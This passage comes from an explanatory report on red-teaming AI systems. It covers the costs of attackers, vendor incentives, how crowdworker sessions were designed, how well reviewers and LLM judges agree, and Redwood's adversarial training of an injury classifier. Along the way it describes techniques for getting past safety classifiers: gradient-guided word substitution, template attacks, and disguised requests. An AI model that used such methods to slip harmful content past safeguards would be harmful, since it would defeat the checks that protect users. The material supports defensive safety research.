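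However, success meant different things for the two groups. The crowdworkers judged for themselves whether they had gotten the model to say something bad. A specialist's attack counted only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action with the right details, so a transfer to the wrong account was a failure. If independent reviewers had rejected half of the crowdworkers' claimed successes, the cost of each confirmed one would have doubled to between $8.57 and $10.86.

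The crowdworkers also had easier targets. Nearly half of their attacks were on a model protected mainly by example conversations showing good behaviour. The specialists attacked four much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with and without the new defence. But a strategy had to work on only one of the four, and some of those models were much weaker than others. Without the defence, the 386 successful strategies together broke 41 of 42 banking scenarios on Claude Haiku 4.5 but only six on Claude Opus 4.7.

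A specialist's success was also more reusable, because it gave the researchers a template into which they could insert other harmful goals, while a crowdworker's success was a single conversation. Zhang and colleagues replayed the successful templates against models that the specialists had never attacked. The costs may also be counted differently, since Anthropic's figures cover only workers' pay, while the $20,000 may include the specialist company's fee.

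The cost of a successful attack depends heavily on the target and the wage. Redwood's contractors needed 13 to 44 minutes per success, depending on the classifier and whether they had the editing tool. That time would have cost about $4 to $15 in wages at the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid on Upwork, or about $30 to $102 at the specialists' rate of $139 an hour. Surge expected the next phase of the work to be significantly harder, because its old strategies would probably fail against the retrained classifier.

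A better way to compare sources is to have each attack the same system in a small pilot and count only the successes that reviewers confirm and that differ from one another. Suppose crowdworkers deliver 100 claimed successes for $500, and specialists deliver ten for $520. Reviewers confirm 50 of the crowdworkers' successes, but only ten are distinct and the rest are variants of them. Eight of the specialists' successes are both confirmed and distinct. The specialists cost about ten times as much per claimed success ($52 compared with $5), but only 30% more per confirmed, distinct success ($65 compared with $50).

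### Suppliers, leaks and incentives

Rival developers often buy from the same few vendors. Scale owns the Outlier platform, and Nieman Lab lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. Sharing a vendor became awkward in 2025, when Scale made a deal with Meta, and OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale. The deal may not have been the only reason, because Fortune notes an earlier report that OpenAI had been winding down that work for months. OpenAI had come to rely more on other suppliers, including Mercor, a newer company that finds experts for AI developers.

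A developer that switches vendors partway through a project may lose the people who know its policy and have learned how its classifier fails. If several companies share a vendor and the same people write attacks for all of them, those attacks will probably leave some of the same gaps in each company's classifier.

Outside workers also make it harder to keep a project secret. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rated the replies. Cox had seen the instruction guides, the workers' Slack channels, the rating system and some users' prompts. None of this was red-teaming material, but a similar leak from a red-teaming project could reveal the policy, its edge cases and a collection of attacks known to work. Large projects are especially exposed, and some of OpenAI's involve more than ten thousand contractors,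 according to an internal document Cox obtained for a later article.

Vendors have a commercial interest in finding failures. If a client pays per successful attack, the vendor earns more when reviewers count doubtful cases as successes. A vendor that also sells training data benefits further, because a long list of failures gives the client a reason to buy more data. This doesn't mean that vendors invent failures, but it is a reason to separate writing attacks from judging them. A developer can pay attackers for their time and have its own staff, or a different company, decide which attacks succeeded. Redwood did this in part, because its staff labelled some of the snippets and their labels overrode the contractors' wherever the two disagreed.

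### Contractors who secretly use AI

Cox reported in 404 Media on 22 September 2026 that OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. The report is based on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors. One admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

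Cox gives no figure for how common this is. The contractors in the article worked on improving ChatGPT's answers, and there is no sign that any of them wrote attacks. But attack writers face the same temptation, particularly when a client pays per conversation.

Contractors who use AI to do their work are difficult to catch. On OpenAI's projects, reviewers check other contractors' work, but they aren't allowed to use AI detection tools because the tools are unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and work finished very quickly, and judge the overall pattern. They mustn't tell workers which signs made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The document containing this rule then leaked, and Cox published some of the signs.

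Signs based on style probably work less well for attacks, because people trying to get past a classifier often write strangely on purpose. A record of each attempt would be more useful, because someone who works out an attack by hand usually leaves failed drafts and small changes, while someone who pastes in a finished attack doesn't.

When an AI-written attack gets past the classifier, the classifier has still made an error, and the developer can train on it. Redwood openly used GPT-3 to paraphrase its contractors' attacks, which gave it over 12,000 more training snippets. But if contractors use AI secretly, the developer pays human rates for attacks it could generate itself. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had an AI agent write 225 attack templates for each model and form of delivery. The developer may also overestimate how easily people can break its classifier, because the time per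 success no longer measures human effort. And a contractor who pastes the instructions into an outside chatbot has passed confidential material to another company.

Secret AI use by reviewers is worse, because the classifier's score doesn't reveal wrong labels. Deliberate sabotage has the same effect. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either rated answers at random or purposely chose the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating the answers. But Redwood collected only one label for 89% of its training snippets, so a careless or dishonest label would have gone into the training data unless an audit caught it.

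## Running the attack sessions and checking the results

Once the rules and attackers are in place, a developer still has to decide what the attackers do at each step, what the software records and who checks the results. Anthropic's 2022 study is a useful example because Ganguli and colleagues published their instructions, interface and statistics in detail. But it predates ChatGPT, so its rankings are too old to use for choosing a defence today.

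### A session in 2022

Each of the 324 US crowdworkers behind the 38,961 attacks used a chat window connected to an AI assistant. The instructions told them to "make the AI behave badly" and gave a short list of example topics. They also asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. A conversation had five steps:

1. The worker wrote a short description of the planned attack.
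2. The worker sent a message, and the assistant returned two replies.
3. The worker picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there.
4. The worker repeated steps 2 and 3, usually for no more than four turns in total.
5. The worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

Each paid task consisted of five conversations, and workers could then choose to do more. The software assigned workers to models at random without telling them which model they were attacking.

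The written plan was meant to make workers think before they typed. It also recorded what each worker was trying to do, and the researchers later used this record to check whether some models had received nastier attacks than others.

Four turns may be too few for some attacks. Xu and colleagues found that, in their own sessions, workers became more likely to provoke an unsafe reply as a conversation went on. They recommend conversations long enough for a worker to find a strategy that works on the particular bot.

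The wording of the instructions can also change the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five real sets of instructions written for people, including Anthropic's. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attempts. More attacks succeeded when the instructions named a broad kind of harm, or one very specific harm, than when they named something in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm.

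The findings on examples and definitions are less certain than the finding on detail. The researchers varied the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which differ in many other ways. The attackers were also language models, so the results may not apply to contractors, who can get bored or try to earn more per hour.

### Why workers saw two replies

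A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Showing two replies gave workers twice as many chances per turn to catch a harmful one. Each choice also produced a training example, a pair of replies with one marked as more harmful. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately didn't define "harmful" and left the judgment to the workers.

Anthropic used these pairs to train a preference model, which reads a conversation and scores the assistant's reply. Less harmful replies should get higher scores. A score means little alone, but the gap between two scores predicts which reply people would prefer. A companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), gives the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring reply as 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is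 the gap. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices workers made.

A model that refused every request would be harmless but useless. Anthropic therefore ran separate sessions in which workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply, and it trained the preference model on the choices from both kinds of session.

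Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply. This let workers push an attack as far as possible, but the conversations kept getting worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise continuing from the better reply when the main goal is to collect training data.

### Results by model type and size

Ganguli and colleagues tested four types of assistant at three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). They measured each attack by the worker's own rating and by the lowest score the preference model gave any of the assistant's replies.

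| Type of assistant | How it worked | Attackers' own ratings | Preference model's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Saw one example conversation before the chat | No clear trend with size | No clear trend with size |
| Prompted | Saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | No harder to attack than the plain type | Little different from the plain type |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and showed the two that the preference model scored as least harmful | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, with no clear trend with size |
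| Human feedback | Learned in training to write replies that the preference model scored highly | No clear trend with size | Harder to attack as it grew, and level with rejection sampling at the largest size |

The best-known result is that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types did not. But this trend appears only in the preference model's scores, and these models had been trained to score well with a preference model. The workers' ratings, which don't have this problem, show no clear trend with size. The larger models may have been safer in ways that a five-point rating was too crude to capture, or they may only have become better at getting high scores from a preference model.

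The result for rejection sampling is more reliable, because the method ranked first on both the attackers' ratings and the scores. However, its replies were often harmless only because they were evasive. Even the best models gave some very harmful replies.

The 14 example conversations made almost no difference on either measure. This surprised the researchers because the same examples had made models less toxic in earlier tests with fixed prompts, which they suggest may be less adversarial than a live attacker.

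Workers differed in skill and hadn't all attacked the same mix of models, so Ganguli and colleagues repeated the analysis with a statistical model that accounted for each worker's ability, how harmful the written plan was and which platform the worker came from. The main results held in this analysis too.

### How pay shapes the attacks

Because Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers per task, some of them reused a fill-in-the-blank insult. One template with 20 targets and 26 first letters yields 520 attacks, enough for 104 paid tasks, and a worker could earn $780 to $988 with almost no thought. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many attacks came from templates.

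Hourly pay removes the reward for speed. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. The difference in quality was an impression, not an experimental result, and pay may not explain it because the two platforms attract different people. Since hourly workers don't earn more by hurrying, there is also reason to keep records of what they produce.

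Better pay for the crowdworkers would have been affordable. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 and that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. If so, doubling the workers' pay would have added at most about 10% to the total.

A developer could also pay extra for attacks that differ from everyone else's. The best available test of this idea involved paraphrasing rather than attacks. In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) paid workers five cents to reword a sentence. Some could earn another five cents if nobody else wrote the same thing, some could earn it for matching another worker, and some had no bonus. The bonuses made no substantial difference. In all three groups, 99% of the correct rewordings were distinct, and a measure of how far the wording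 changed was 69 with the novelty bonus, 66 with no bonus and 68 with the matching bonus.

The examples workers saw mattered more. When both examples changed only individual words, the measure fell from 68 to 55. When workers reworded another worker's sentence instead of the original, it rose to 74. This suggests that a developer should vary the examples and starting points it gives attackers before paying for a novelty bonus. A bonus might still help with attacks, though. In this experiment, exact copies were already rare, the bonus was tiny, and each worker could take part only once, so nobody had much chance to develop a template.

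A team can also cap the number of attacks each person submits. A small group wrote most of Anthropic's attacks, and a model can learn the habits of such writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three datasets of crowd-written questions and sentences. One worker had written 24% of the examples in one dataset, and a model could recognise that person's writing with an F1 of 0.8. When the researchers tested a model only on writers it hadn't trained on, its accuracy on that dataset fell by up to 23 points compared with a random split. Accuracy on the other two datasets fell in only about half of the tests.

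On the two smaller datasets, moving a few of a prolific writer's examples into the training set raised accuracy on the rest of that person's work by 10 to 20 points, so the new writers' questions weren't simply harder. Geva and colleagues didn't test caps. They recommend using different writers for training and testing, which is easy if the developer records who wrote each attack.

A strict cap on how many times each worker can repeat the task would send the best attackers away. Xu and colleagues found that letting workers repeat the task led to useful self-selection, because those who were good at provoking the bot tended to come back. It is probably better to let them continue but limit how much of the test set comes from any one person.

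Removing duplicates takes little work, but the simplest method catches very little. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest on Gray Swan's Arena. The organisers computed a hash, a short code derived from the exact text, for each attack and deleted repeats of the same hash against the same model and goal. That left 271,588 attempts. Entrants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of attempts.

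Changing a single letter produces a different hash, so this method would have kept all 520 template attacks. To find them, a developer has to compare wording, for example by grouping attacks that share nearly all their words. The developer can then keep some attacks from each group for training and count each group once when testing.

Audits can find what the automatic checks miss. Bai and colleagues read samples of conversations from each of the roughly 20 people who had written about 80% of their data, checking for sophistication and variety. They invited the good writers to keep working and banned a few of the worst, but didn't measure how much this improved the data. Checking people instead of individual items makes sense if the problems come from a few workers, and Jiang and colleagues found that they often do: 8% of their workers wrote half of the ungrammatical sentences.

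### How far reviewers agree

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether other people agreed with the attackers' ratings of their own success. They sampled 1,000 attacks on the largest models, half on prompted models and half on models trained with human feedback. Three reviewers read each conversation and rated the attack on the same scale from 0 to 4.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for three or more raters that corrects for lucky agreement:

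κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer, averaged over all the attacks. Pₑ is the share that would match if everyone rated at random but used each answer as often as the real raters did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance and a negative value means less than chance. (The paper gives minus infinity as the value for no agreement, which is a mistake.)

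Suppose raters call 35% of attacks successful and 65% unsuccessful. Two raters labeling at random at those rates would agree on 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5%, of attacks. If pairs of raters actually agree on 77%, kappa is (0.77 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.49. They achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

| Who rated, and how | Fleiss's kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker and three reviewers, on the five-point scale | 0.32 |
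| Attacker and three reviewers, with 3 or 4 as "yes" and 0 to 2 as "no" | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only, "yes" or "no" | 0.55 |

The first figure is low partly because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a disagreement, just like a 0 and a 4. Reducing the scale to "yes" or "no" removes many of these small differences. Agreement rose again when the attackers' ratings were excluded, which suggests that they judged their own work somewhat differently from people who only read the transcript.

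Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair" agreement, while Jiang and colleagues, using a scale from a medical statistics textbook, call 0.36 "fair" and 0.50 "moderate". These labels are only conventions, and converting kappa into a rate of disagreement is more informative. If reviewers called 35% of attacks successful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two reviewers disagreed on about one attack in five.

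The choices between two replies were no more consistent. On about 320 comparisons, some about helpfulness, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. The choices of the largest preference model, which was trained on crowdworkers' choices, matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did. Training on thousands of choices probably averages out some individual mistakes, but it doesn't remove errors that most workers share.

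### Why attacks attract disagreement

Redwood's labellers answered a much narrower question and had a written definition of injury. Even so, Ziegler and colleagues found that the labellers disagreed on 10.2% of attacks, compared with about 0.4% of random snippets.

People agree more often on random snippets than on attacks partly because only 2.4% of random snippets contain an injury, so two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. A gap remains after correcting for chance. Using the share of injuries in each of Redwood's test sets, agreement beyond chance is roughly 0.92 for random snippets and 0.62 for attacks.

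Most of the remaining gap arises because an attack must be text that the classifier scores as harmless but a person judges harmful. The classifier learned from people's labels, so it recognises many of the signs that make an injury obvious to people. When a contractor removes those signs to lower the score, the injury usually becomes less obvious to readers too.

A better classifier pushes attackers further toward mild or ambiguous injuries. A Redwood researcher rated ten attacks on each classifier for how serious and how certain the injury was, without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted. The worst attack on the original classifier mentioned that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only hinted that a character's father was dead.

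Labelling mistakes are also concentrated among the recorded successes. If a reviewer wrongly labels a harmless passage as harmful and the classifier correctly allows it, the project records a successful attack. Suppose this happens 20 times in every 1,000 attempts. These mistakes would make up a tenth of the recorded successes against a weak classifier that misses 180 real attacks, but half against a strong one that misses only 20. As the classifier improves, it therefore becomes more important for the developer to check the labels before concluding that attackers are still getting through.

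### Checking the labels

Gold-standard questions are ones the developer already knows the answers to, such as Redwood's ten test snippets, which labellers had to get right. If mistakes are independent, a labeller who is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, and one who is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance. A short test removes people who are careless or have misunderstood the policy, but it lets through many who are only fairly accurate. Gold-standard questions also tend to be easy, since the developer has to be sure of the answers. A developer can add borderline cases that its policy has already settled, and mix new gold-standard questions into the regular work so that labellers can't relax after the test.

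A second label catches mistakes that only one person makes. Redwood collected two labels for everything in its test sets and sent disagreements to a more trusted auditor. If each person, including the auditor, is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both labellers will be wrong on 0.25% of items and they will disagree on 9.5%. The auditor will get 5% of those disagreements wrong, so the final error rate will be about 0.7% instead of 5%. Each item will need slightly more than two labels on average.

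The gain from a second label is smaller on attacks, because both labellers are likely to make the same mistake about a well-hidden harm. A developer with a limited budget should still buy second labels for attacks first, since most of the disagreements are about attacks.

When labellers disagreed about a training snippet that no Redwood staff member had labelled, the snippet got the most common label. In a tie, "Yes" took priority over "Unsure", and "Unsure" over "No". This rule is sensible for training a cautious classifier, but in a test set it would count doubtful cases as failures.

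### Language models as judges

Large projects produce more conversations than people can read, so many now use a language model to decide whether each attack succeeded. Published checks give very different impressions of how good these judges are.

Some comparisons of automated judges with human reviewers are encouraging. *RedDarwin* (2026), which describes an automated attack system, reports that two people checked 100 replies and agreed with the system's judge on 95 and 96 of them. The judge counted 47 replies as successful attacks, and the two people counted 42 and 45. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labeled 150 of 300 replies unsafe, and human reviewers labeled 136 unsafe.

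Totals can be similar because errors cancel out, so it is better to count false alarms and misses separately. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take spoken input, gives both counts for 500 replies. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 replies that people considered harmless (14%) and missed 3 of the 186 they considered harmful (2%). In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous.

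Other attacks cause the opposite error. *Say It Differently* (2025) tested requests phrased in different styles and found that GPT-4.1 reliably judged clearly harmful instructions but often missed subtler harm, such as persuasive misinformation. A judge that does well on blunt requests may therefore do badly on the indirect attacks that contractors write against a strong classifier.

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low success rate. *ATTCK-R* (2026), another paper on automated jailbreaking, estimates that its judge wrongly flags about 12% of harmless conversations and misses about 15% of harmful ones. The table applies those rates to two invented sets of 2,000 attacks.

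| | 5% really succeed | 45% really succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real successes that the judge flags | 85 of 100 | 765 of 900 |
| Failures that the judge wrongly flags | 228 of 1,900 | 132 of 1,100 |
| Success rate that the judge reports | 15.7% | 44.9% |

In the first case the judge's errors triple the measured success rate, but in the second the two kinds of error almost cancel. *ATTCK-R* gives an expected error of about 2.5 percentage points in its success rates, but with these error rates, the error is that small only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%. The researchers had also discarded 21 of the 300 conversations in their check, apparently because the two human annotators disagreed, which would have removed some of the hardest cases.

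A developer that knows both error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false positive rate from the reported success rate, then dividing by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In the first case, (0.157 − 0.12) / 0.73 gives back the true 5%. But if the false positive rate were really 14%, the same reported figure would imply a true success rate of only about 2%. When successes are rare, having people check every attack the judge flags is safer.

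*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the harshest assessment. It ran five kinds of attack on four models and used one judge to pick out replies that looked harmful. People labelled 6,642 of those replies and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced selection of the replies, four other judges did little better than chance.

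The near-chance results may not hold in ordinary use, because the researchers left out every reply that the first judge considered safe, including most plain refusals, so the other judges saw mainly difficult cases. All four judges date from 2024, and newer models probably do better. But one of the attack methods in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and with that many, even a judge that is rarely wrong will flag a harmless reply.

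Contractors can do the same by hand. If they see the judge's verdict and earn a bonus for each success, they have a reason to keep rewording until the judge makes a mistake. A developer can avoid this by hiding the verdict or paying only for successes that a person has confirmed.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix this. In the same study, the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong. One judge was right about a reply only 17% of the time when all the others were wrong about it.

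Models also make mistakes in recognising attempted attacks, which is a separate task from judging whether an attack worked. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 91 successful jailbreaks, most of them in Italian, giving it only the attacker's messages. The model recognised 65.9% as attempted jailbreaks, and 78.0% when its instructions included a list of known tactics. The test contained no innocent conversations, so the list may simply have made the model more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak.

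Judges are still useful for sorting large numbers of conversations, as long as people check random samples of both the replies the judges pass and the ones they flag. A developer that checks only flagged replies, as the coin-flip study did, can measure false alarms but not how many successful attacks the judge missed. Developers should check both samples again whenever contractors change tactics or the model changes, because the judge's error rates may differ on the new replies.

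## Training a classifier on the attacks

Once reviewers have confirmed a batch of attacks, a developer can retrain its classifier on them and send contractors to attack the new version. Dinan and colleagues did this three times in 2019. Researchers call the method adversarial training, and it works as a loop:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary text that people have labelled harmful or harmless.
2. Set the threshold by checking how much harmless text the classifier flags and how much the product can tolerate.
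3. Have contractors look for harmful items that score below the threshold.
4. Have reviewers who can't see the scores label every item.
5. Keep some items for testing and add the rest to the training data, including those that reviewers judged harmless.
6. Retrain on everything so far and go back to step 2.

The loop has no fixed end. A developer might stop when another round no longer noticeably increases the time it takes to find a successful attack, or when the budget runs out.

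Attacks have a strong effect on training because the classifier gets them wrong. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. For a harmful message with score p, the usual loss is −ln p. A harmful message that scores 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, while an attack that got through with a score of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. Wrong labels have just as strong an effect. If a reviewer marks a harmless message that scores 0.05 as harmful, its loss is also 3.0, and training pushes the classifier to flag more harmless messages like it.

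The rejected attacks in step 5 are worth keeping. A contractor thought they looked harmful, so they tend to lie close to the boundary the classifier has to learn. And if a developer throws them away, every item contractors wrote will be labelled "harmful", so the classifier can score well just by recognising how contractors write.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research ran this loop in 2022 as a rehearsal for future AI systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic, so the team wanted no failures at all, not just good average performance. Ziegler and colleagues chose a simple task. A language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier blocked the fourth if it seemed to introduce an injury. Most people can recognise an injury without special training, and small models could do the task reasonably well.

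A snippet counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, its fourth sentence introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than a reader would have expected. Illness and death counted as injuries. The harm had to have begun by the end of the fourth sentence.

Redwood found its labellers through Upwork, Surge and a Facebook post. More than 100 people took part, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels.

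The team trained the original classifier on 166,210 snippets. Injuries are rare in random fan fiction, so the team used rules of thumb to find more violent passages. One rule selected passages that had the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword and didn't mention food such as bread. The rules raised the share of injurious snippets to 10%. The team then collected three kinds of attack and trained a new classifier after each.

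| Kind of attack | How Redwood obtained it | Snippets for training | Share judged injurious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Contractors wrote passages and checked the score | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased | GPT-3 reworded manual attacks, and the team kept versions that the classifier passed | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted | Contractors edited injurious passages with software that suggested changes | 4,904 | 62% |

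More than half of the manual attacks were not injurious. The paraphrases failed even more often, probably because rewording tended to remove the injury. The failed attacks stayed in the training data as harmless examples. Each time the team added attacks, it removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so all four classifiers trained on equally many snippets and any improvement had to come from the kind of data rather than the amount. By the end, attacks made up about 11% of the training set.

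### How the rewriting tool worked

The tool showed the contractor an injurious passage and the classifier's score, which changed as the contractor edited the passage. It also highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers, and the tool measured a word's influence by calculating how quickly the score would change if that word's numbers changed slightly.

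When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's score. A second language model had suggested them as plausible fits for that spot. The contractor could accept one or type something else, as long as the passage still described an injury.

In one session that Redwood published step by step, the classifier's score fell from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes. It rose twice, both times after the attacker edited the passage by hand. The tool was good at finding words that lowered the score, but a person had to keep the passage coherent and make sure it still described an injury.

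### What the training achieved

To measure the gain, Redwood timed contractors as they attacked the original classifier and the one trained on all three kinds of attack.

| Average time per successful attack | Original classifier | Final classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time needed in both cases, though the 44-minute figure has a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks written against earlier versions, and most attacks that beat the final classifier also beat the earlier versions. So most of the remaining weaknesses were old ones that training hadn't fixed.

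Training on the attacks did not improve the classifier's performance on ordinary text, where every version missed only two or three of 2,447 injurious snippets. These counts are too small to rule out a real change, since two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. But Redwood also compared the classifiers at higher thresholds, where all of them missed more, and again found no meaningful difference.

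The classifiers all missed so few harmful snippets because Redwood had set the threshold extremely low, at about 0.002. At that threshold they also flagged about a quarter of the harmless snippets, which was acceptable because the story generator could write another sentence. Readers who compared filtered and unfiltered stories liked them about equally.

A chatbot's classifier needs a far lower false positive rate than a classifier in a system that can discard inputs, because a chatbot has to respond to each user's question. For one of the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a set of real user conversations.

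Several other ideas made no difference. Redwood worried that the attacks were too few to have much effect on the classifier, and tried including each one three to five times in the training data. It also tried loss functions that gave more weight to scores near the threshold. Under the usual loss function, raising a harmful item's score from 1% to 2% reduces the loss by ln 2, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. But when the threshold is very low, only the first change can affect whether the classifier blocks the item. The classifiers trained with the new loss functions behaved much like the others.

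Redwood also tried to replace the contractors with a language model. It rewarded the model for writing passages on which two classifiers disagreed, hoping that one of them had missed an injury. But they often disagreed because one had wrongly flagged a harmless passage. The model's passages also became repetitive.

### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood soon said publicly that its first announcement had been too positive. Redwood had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury, and the result fell well short. The team didn't conclude that adversarial training fails, because its own choices could explain the weak results.

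Follow-up tests showed that the final classifier had barely learned to recognise the attacks. Redwood tested it on tool-assisted rewrites kept out of training. With a threshold of 0.5, which flags only text rated more likely than not to contain an injury, the classifier let through at least 99% of them, although labellers had judged most such rewrites injurious. At the real threshold of about 0.002, it had caught nearly all the injurious ones, so most of those must have scored between 0.002 and 0.5, high enough to be blocked but too low to indicate a likely injury. Redwood thought that its classifier, with 304 million parameters, was too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-written attacks.

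Redwood's staff could also still use the rewriting tool to write passages that clearly described a death but that the classifier missed. One took about 40 minutes to write and scored 0.1%. Contractors needed 26 minutes on average for their mostly borderline attacks, so finding a serious failure was not much harder for a skilled attacker than finding a borderline one was for a contractor.

Redwood blamed its instructions for the borderline attacks. It had told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the passage injurious. This encouraged them to write about mild injuries, so the training data contained few of the severe cases that the team most wanted to eliminate. Redwood concluded that it should have rewarded severity. A developer could do this by having reviewers grade the seriousness of each harm and paying more for serious ones, or by rejecting attacks below a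 certain grade.

### Learning the style of an attack

Redwood also suspected that its own tool had left signs in the text, and that much of the gain came from the classifier recognising them. In the original training data, 10% of snippets were injurious, compared with 62% of tool-assisted rewrites. A classifier that couldn't recognise injuries, but could recognise the odd word choices that come from accepting many suggested replacements, could lower its loss by giving every oddly worded passage a score near 0.62.

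A classifier that had learned to associate odd wording with injury would catch new attacks made with the tool, so contractors would need much longer to find one that worked. But it would be no better at detecting injuries described in plain prose. With a threshold of 0.002, even a weak association would be enough to block a passage, which fits what Redwood found when it raised the threshold to 0.5.

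Style probably isn't the whole explanation, because attacks written without the tool also took about twice as long after training, and they wouldn't contain its suggested words. But the classifier had also trained on manual attacks, which may have had a recognisable style of their own.

The problem also occurs with larger models and other teams' tools. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin trained classifiers on the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads each prompt, then scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

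The classifier's AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. This means the share of pairs the classifier put in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The gap was similar or larger for three other language models.

Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the answer right by recognising the source. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. The gap also appeared in datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, so the single-class datasets don't fully explain it. Common remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or balancing the two classes, didn't close the gap.

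Classifiers can also react to an attack's disguise rather than to the harmful request. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several guard models (safety classifiers built from language models) on harmful questions about finance, medicine and law. Some flagged the questions more often after a jailbreak method had disguised them. The researchers suggest that these models missed harm that takes specialist knowledge to recognize, but noticed the strange format of the disguised questions. If so, an attacker would be more likely to get past these models by asking the question without a disguise.

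The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on harmful and harmless prompts written in the same style. For its guard model *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI generated harmful prompts together with harmless counterparts that share their topic, vocabulary and tone. A request for help with arson, for example, might be paired with a question from someone investigating a fire. Contractors could likewise use the same tool to write a harmless version of each attack. This would cost more, but the classifier could no longer use the tool's style to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts.

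### Fixed and updated models

Another remedy is to retrain more often. While contractors were using the rewriting tool, Redwood updated the classifier they were attacking only once, and many of them found a simple trick and kept using it. Redwood concluded that it should have collected many small batches and retrained after each, so that a trick would soon stop working and contractors would have to find another. If the classifier also learned to recognise the marks of the tool, contractors would have to write attacks that looked like ordinary text.

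Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, had already tested frequent updates, though not on safety. Their task was language inference, which means deciding whether a statement definitely follows from a passage. Crowdworkers read one of ten paragraphs, on subjects such as the life of Michael Faraday or the causes of sound, and wrote statements about it. The researchers collected 20 rounds of 550 statements in each of three ways:

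- With no model, workers simply wrote statements.
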